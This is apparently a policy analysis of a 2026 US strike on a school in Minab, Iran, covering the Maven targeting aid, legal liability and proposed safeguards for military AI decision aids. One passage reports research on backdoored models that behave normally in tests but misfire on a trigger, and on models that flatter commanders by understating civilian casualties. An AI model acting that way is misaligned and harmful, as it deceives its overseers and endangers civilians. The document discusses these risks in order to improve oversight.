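*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the civilian harm programme the Pentagon ended in 2025 had called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine that year. Central Command's own team fell from ten to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Officials told The Intercept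 that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. This is plausible but does not prove that the policies would have saved this school. The wrong entry went uncorrected even while the programme was growing, and one defence official told The Intercept that Pentagon leaders would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. To link the cuts to the strike, investigators would have to show that the missing staff would have reviewed the Minab target and had enough influence to get it removed.

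### Whether Maven recommended the school

US forces acknowledged using AI to compile and sort targets, according to *AI, international law, and the Minab test*. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence establishes whether the school was among them.

Officials investigating the strike examined whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times (2026), which adds that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Pentagon officials say that Maven cannot select targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. These statements fit several versions of events. Planners may have copied the school from the old database into a strike plan without any suggestion from Maven. Or Maven may have ranked the old entry among other targets and presented it to an analyst. A person would still have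 made the decision in that case, but the software would have made a neglected record look like a current recommendation.

System logs could settle this if they record who or what first proposed the building as a target, which data appeared on the screen and how long each reviewer spent on it.

Maven could also have contributed indirectly. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that the people who must judge AI output are under great pressure because AI works fast and commanders demand many targets quickly. That pressure could have kept reviewers from noticing the school even if the mistaken entry came from an old database.

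### Competing accounts of blame

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. By March 11 a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation that was to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, which is not a formal acceptance of responsibility.

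Central Command received the investigation's findings in April. An official said the delay that followed was because the findings needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

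Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). Crootof, writing in Lawfare, gives Anthropic some credit for warning publicly that its technology was not fit for such purposes, and blames the Pentagon for ignoring the warning.

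Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, also holds people responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. He therefore criticizes the institution as well as whoever approved the strike.

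The companies' statements and Shanahan's could all be true, since software can work as its maker intended and still display a false record, which a person then approves. Völkerrechtsblog warns that the phrase "human error" can hide the earlier stages of collecting, analysing and classifying intelligence, in which AI may have been involved.

### The UN mission's case for a war crime

On September 17 the mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the United States had aimed at the building without properly verifying the target, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence", but it did not claim that anyone knew the building was a school. The mission considered recklessness sufficient for wilfulness and therefore concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, according to Anzalone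 (2026), in *UN Report*.

The mission reasons that even a precise strike is indiscriminate if the attacker has not taken proper care to find out whether the people in the building are civilians or fighters.

The mission had serious limits. Its chair, Sara Hossain, explained in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that its members could not enter Iran and that fear of reprisals discouraged witnesses. The 73 interviews behind its report also covered Iran's crackdown on protesters. The mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply, Shalev reports, so it had no American account of how planners chose the target. The missing account matters more for establishing what the planners knew than for establishing where the missiles landed.

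Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that a reckless attack may be criminal even if American leaders would never have struck a school on purpose. The Yugoslav tribunal's rulings support this view, but the Rome Statute is stricter. The International Criminal Court would normally have no jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. The mission attributed recklessness to a state, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless.

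### Who could be liable

The crew that launched the missiles has the best defence. An order to attack a naval building is not manifestly unlawful, and a crew firing from a great distance would normally not see the school. That would change only if someone had told them the building was a school.

The analysts who reviewed the site mainly risk a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. According to a legal analysis quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), this charge is more realistic than one under the Rome Statute because a prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. Each analyst's liability would depend mainly on which images they opened, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to correct the database. The analyst who flagged the change in 2019 may have done everything the job required. An order to use Maven would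 help the others' defense only if the software hid the record's age or the pace made checking impossible.

The case against the officials who bypassed the warnings may be the strongest, if CNN's sources are right. An alert naming the Minab site would be much better evidence of recklessness than a routine notice attached to thousands of old entries. Investigators would also need to know who chose to proceed and how long a fresh check would have taken, because "expediency" would be a very poor excuse for skipping a check that took ten minutes.

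The commander who approved the strike may not have known about the alerts. Under the reasonable commander test, the main question would be whether he or she should have asked for vetting. Failing to ask could support a dereliction charge even if no subordinate had committed a crime.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials who cut civilian protection staff are less directly connected to the strike. As with the official in the depot case, a prosecutor would first have to show an underlying crime, and then that they knew the cuts would leave targets like this one unchecked. Their political responsibility is easier to establish, because they chose to remove people whose job was to prevent such mistakes.

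Palantir's liability depends on what Maven did and what the company had disclosed. If the alerts appeared inside Maven, they would help Palantir, because its software would have warned the users. If Maven removed the date from an old record or gave it a misleadingly high ranking, Palantir's defense would be weaker. Anthropic's position depends on whether Claude processed the entry. Even then, foreign victims would face the obstacles that defeated the families of the Flight 655 victims.

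The claim against the United States as a state depends least on facts that are still unknown. Its forces apparently aimed at a civilian building, its own analyst had noticed the change, and public information could have revealed the mistake. Full records of the target review would show whether the military took every feasible precaution, but the available evidence suggests it did not.

### What changed afterwards

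No one is publicly known to have been disciplined for the strike, but Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command had changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises that report, describes dozens of changes to Maven by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners also use more public information and must follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating targets before a strike.

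Public information is useful because it does not depend on the military's old records. An automated comparison with Google Maps, which some targeting experts have proposed, might have caught the Minab entry. But Maven still cannot correct the central database, so unless a person does, the same error could reappear in another plan. An analyst may also assume that a target is safe to attack because nothing was flagged, although a new clinic or school may not yet appear on any public map.

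The military is also using AI to assess civilian harm while employing fewer people to do so. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. One defence official thought a related Maven tool gave civilians better protection. But the Pentagon had abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm, which could have helped it check whether such tools work. In May, Cooper said he knew of only one active civilian casualty investigation after American forces had used 13,629 munitions.

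If CNN's sources are right, the people planning the Minab strike already had software warnings and ignored them. New alerts would be a stronger safeguard if the software blocked a strike on a fixed target until a named person had resolved them.

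## Which medical safeguards fit AI aids and brain devices

The FDA's 1999 rule for giving troops unapproved drugs without consent required outside review, written information, medical records and a one-year limit. Similar safeguards could apply to AI aids and brain devices. But a targeting aid stays outside the user's body and changes after approval, and the drug rules weren't designed for products like that.

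The table compares the main safeguards in the United States. "Exists" means that law, regulation or ordinary medical practice already provides the safeguard in at least some cases.

| Safeguard | AI aids | Wearable sensors | Implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent approval | Could exist. Pentagon staff test software, but no outside regulator approves it. | Exists for medical uses. The FDA generally does not review wellness headbands. | Exists. But FDA approval for patients does not show that healthy soldiers would benefit. |
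| A named official who signs | Could exist. An official could sign for each version and its known faults. | Could exist. An official could sign for who sees the readings and how they may use them. | Could exist as an extra check. The president's drug waiver does not cover devices, so a signature cannot replace consent to a trial. |
| Information for the user | Could exist. Analysts need current error rates for each type of target. | Exists in research. In service, wearers would need to know the false-alarm rate and who receives their data. | Exists. Surgeons explain the operation, but nobody knows the long-term effects on healthy people. |
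| A right to refuse | Makes no sense as protection for civilians, because another analyst can take over. A right to reject individual targets could exist. | Exists in research. Could exist in service, because commanders have other ways to manage fatigue. | Exists in trials of unapproved implants. The case for extending it to approved ones is strong, because removal requires surgery. |
| Records | Could exist cheaply, because software can log each decision. | Could exist, but stored brain data can harm the wearer. A log of who viewed it is safer. | Exists in medical files. Civilian doctors would also need the device's settings. |
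| Follow-up | Could exist, covering both the people attacked and the analysts' skills. | Could exist. Researchers could check whether pilots flagged as tired really perform worse. | Exists in trials. Soldiers might need it for life. |
| Expiry | Could exist. Approval could lapse with each update, and a commander can switch the aid off. | Could exist. Permission could lapse and the force could delete the data. | Makes no sense for the implant itself, which stays in the body when permission lapses. |

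### Who bears the risk

A person's consent to taking a drug carries moral weight because the drug mainly endangers that person, whereas a targeting aid mainly endangers people near the target. The analyst cannot accept that danger for them, just as a pilot who signed a Dexedrine form could not accept a risk for the Canadians at Tarnak Farm. Analysts do face some risks of their own, such as trauma or blame for a mistake, but their consent would not make civilians any safer.

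Nobody can realistically ask the civilians at risk for consent. Medicine faces a similar problem when researchers want to test an emergency treatment on unconscious patients. The FDA allows some of these trials if outsiders review them and the researchers consult the local community beforehand and publish their plans and results. The comparison is imperfect because the patients may benefit from the treatment, and an army cannot consult an enemy city. But it can let outsiders examine the risk, and it can publish what happened afterwards.

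Consent is a better safeguard for brain devices than for AI aids because the wearer bears much of the risk. A stimulator that affects decisions about shooting also endangers other people, so the military would need both the wearer's consent and evidence that the device is safe for those people.

### Why medical consent law leaves out software

American medical consent law covers drugs, biological products and medical devices. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing disease or affecting the body. A targeting aid influences what an analyst believes, as a map does, but it has no medical purpose. It therefore does not need FDA approval, and there is no consent requirement for the president to waive.

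Military policy does not fill this gap. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons, not decision aids. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute the neglect of decision aids to the mistaken assumption that they leave human judgement intact. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, but a guidebook for testers gives analysts no rights.

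The directive's scope may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would extend the guidelines to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling this a "big change". The bill would bring targeting aids under weapons policy but would not create a consent requirement.

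### When a test becomes research on its users

Research rules could apply to a targeting aid even though it is not a medical product, because they also cover studies of people. The Department of the Air Force applies the Common Rule's test of whether a study is designed to produce generalizable knowledge, even if the programme is not labelled research.

The answer therefore depends on what the military wants to learn. Suppose an Air Force laboratory gives half of a group of analysts a new screen that explains each recommendation, compares how many wrong targets the two halves catch, and plans to publish the results. The analysts are research subjects and would normally have to consent. If a command instead gives the screen to everyone and counts the targets they process, and only the officials in charge of the programme will use the figures, this is programme evaluation. The analysts then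 have no right to decline.

Formal operational testing is also exempt. Statute defines it as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether equipment suits typical military users. An analyst in such a test might use the same unproven screen as the laboratory's volunteers, but under more pressure and without their right to refuse.

The Air Force does not let human research use the exemption from research rules for authorised operational activities. It reasons that human research seeks general knowledge, so it is never "solely" in support of the mission. Air Force test guidance must also include a check for human research before any test event. Only review boards and specially designated officials can formally decide whether a study is research, so a programme manager cannot declare that it is not.

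Giving troops an untested aid in wartime does not usually count as research under the law, however little anyone knows about its faults. This discourages forces from studying the aids they issue, because they need analysts' consent to study how an aid affects them but not to issue it.

### The case for treating an aid as equipment

Soldiers use rifles and radios under orders, although both can fail and get people killed. The military relies on testing and training to make such equipment acceptable, and it has long treated some testing as part of the job. For example, an older Department of Defense directive on human subjects excluded test pilots, test engineers and routine military training.

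A right to opt out would also disrupt a headquarters whose staff share one system. If an aid reduces mistakes, civilians should not lose that protection because an analyst dislikes the software. Strict controls can outlast their usefulness. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves.

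These are good reasons not to require consent, but they assume that the military treats software as carefully as other equipment. A unit can identify a faulty batch of ammunition and withdraw it, and a radio that worked in spring will usually work the same way in autumn. An AI aid is less likely to be this consistent because the Department of War has a 30-day target for new AI models and testing rules that can be waived. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. If the Pentagon issues an aid without proper testing, it cannot rely on the comparison with rifles and radios.

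An AI decision aid also differs from a rifle in that it can suggest whom to shoot. An ordinary analyst using one lacks a test pilot's special training in finding faults.

### The case for treating an aid as an experiment

Some faults may appear only after an aid is in use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but attacks the wrong forces when a particular trigger appears. A model might also produce answers that commanders want, for example by understating expected civilian casualties. Researchers have observed these kinds of behaviour in experiments with advanced models, though the experiments do not establish how often they would occur in a targeting system. But if testing cannot rule out such faults, the first people to use each version are partly testing it.

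An aid may also change its users. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that officers develop practical wisdom by making decisions and can lose it by repeatedly deferring to software. They call this loss "moral deskilling" and think it could happen even if the software made better decisions than the officers. They argue from Aristotle's account of how habits form character, not from measurements of officers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The Senate committee's draft bill would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

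However, research rules would mainly protect the analysts, who could decline to take part. A civilian beside a target would almost certainly not count as a research subject. Since many troops like Maven, an army could probably find enough volunteers to carry out the same strikes. The rules would also give analysts little financial protection, because Air Force consent forms for riskier studies must state that the service does not compensate people for research injuries.

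It makes more sense to treat an aid as equipment and borrow the stopping rules that medical trials often use, which researchers set before they see the results. A command could commit in advance to suspending a version if, for example, more than three of 200 randomly chosen nominations turned out to be wrong. Someone outside the command should check them, since commanders under pressure to use the aid have a reason to explain mistakes away.

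### Substitutes for consent

The software could protect an analyst's freedom to reject a target by showing "not verified" as prominently as "accept" and saving the analyst's reason. A commander could overrule the analyst, but only under the commander's own name. The military would also have to ban punishments and bad performance reports for withholding approval, much as the 2005 anthrax vaccine authorisation protected people who declined the shots.

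Nicholas Carroll argues in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that commanders should treat questioning a machine's output as good leadership and not as insubordination. That attitude would help, but an analyst with a less tolerant commander needs a written rule protecting the right to reject outputs. An analyst could also abuse that right by rejecting everything. Exercises with planted false targets would help identify such abuse, because a careful analyst would reject the planted targets and accept most of the others. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

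Analysts also need to know how often the aid is wrong, and in what circumstances. An aid with an average error rate of 3 percent could have a rate of 1 percent for tanks and 20 percent for buildings in old satellite images. The people who check the targets should have these figures even if the military has to keep them secret from an enemy who could exploit them. Where testers have no reliable figure, the screen should show that the error rate is unknown.

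Approval of one version should not cover the next. US medical device law offers a practical model. Since 2022, it has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application each time. A military could require each update to pass tests on a fixed set of old cases, including past mistakes such as the Minab school. Much of this testing could run automatically within the Pentagon's 30 days. Testers would need to keep some cases secret from the developer, and the command would need to keep the old version in case the new one failed.

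This method works less well for software that keeps learning in the field. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* explains that acceptance milestones rely on testers being able to characterise a system's behaviour and lock it in, but some electronic-warfare systems learn as they operate. For targeting, the safest option is to switch off learning between reviews. A force that needs continuous learning could instead make approval expire after a short period.

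An incident register would help the military find faults that testers missed. The Senate committee's draft would create one for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal faults before anyone dies, as when an analyst rejects a wrong target. The register should record the software version so investigators can tell whether one update caused a series of errors. Civil aviation has a good precedent. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, and people who report promptly can avoid some penalties.

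Someone must also be accountable for the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. On its own, this could make the nearest officer a scapegoat for a fault officials already knew about. Carroll suggests that armed forces also define who validates a system, approves its use and monitors it. The official who approves each version should sign a list of its known faults, so that the officer using it is not blamed for them.

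### The Australian 90-second scenario

Major Matthew Jefferies, an Australian Army officer with 25 years of service (*Matthew Jefferies*, The Cove), has proposed procedures for units that cannot wait for formal doctrine. In the scenario they address, which he also describes in The Cove, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The target is one of seven and has a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff have spent 16 hours studying it.

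Even if all seven targets had a score as high as 0.94, and the scores were accurate and independent, there would be about a 35 percent chance that at least one target was wrong.

Jefferies gives no measured times for his five procedures and leaves each unit to decide how much delay a second authority may add. The estimates below assume people speak at 150 words a minute and take five seconds to answer each legal question.

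| Procedure | What people do | Estimated delay before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence call-and-response | The operator states the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source. The commander acknowledges each one. | About 15 seconds |
| Bias flag | Someone marks the target if the data's origin is unknown, an ally supplied it, or the model has recently changed. | Almost none, if the mark is already there |
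| Second pair of eyes | A second authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk. | At least 30 seconds for a briefing and an answer |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks about the evidence, expected civilian harm, data source, rules of engagement and any remaining doubt. | About 55 seconds |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, score, evidence and any flags, and reviews the strike. | None |

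Together these steps would take about 100 seconds, which is more than the commander has. The legal script alone exceeds the legal officer's allotted time, because reading its five questions aloud (76 words) takes about 30 seconds before anyone has answered.

The unit could save time by doing some of the work earlier. The target had been on the list since the previous shift, so staff could have already established where the data came from and whether Australian rules allowed the strike. Asking and answering the other three legal questions would take about 31 seconds. The call-and-response brings the total to 46 seconds, leaving 44 for the second authority. That is still a short time to judge whether people should die, but the commander would at least hear from someone who could disagree.

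The bias flag is a weaker safeguard because it changes only the paperwork and the later review, and does not stop a strike. If a supplier updates its model every month, nearly every target could carry a "recently updated" flag, and people would soon ignore it. A flag would be more useful if it automatically brought in the second authority.

Units should also be careful about treating 90 seconds as normal. Jefferies wrote in an earlier article for The Cove, *The 90-Second War*, that AI had cut the time from sensor to commander from hours to minutes. Defence analysts projected a time of under 90 seconds for "discrete instances". A procedure designed for the fastest case would drop checks that there is time for in most decisions.

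Jefferies ends the scenario article by telling officers, "You can say no," but none of his five procedures protects an officer who does. A unit could add a rule that if any check is unfinished when time runs out, the strike does not go ahead unless the target is about to attack someone. An officer who lets a target go would then be following procedure and would not have to justify defying it.
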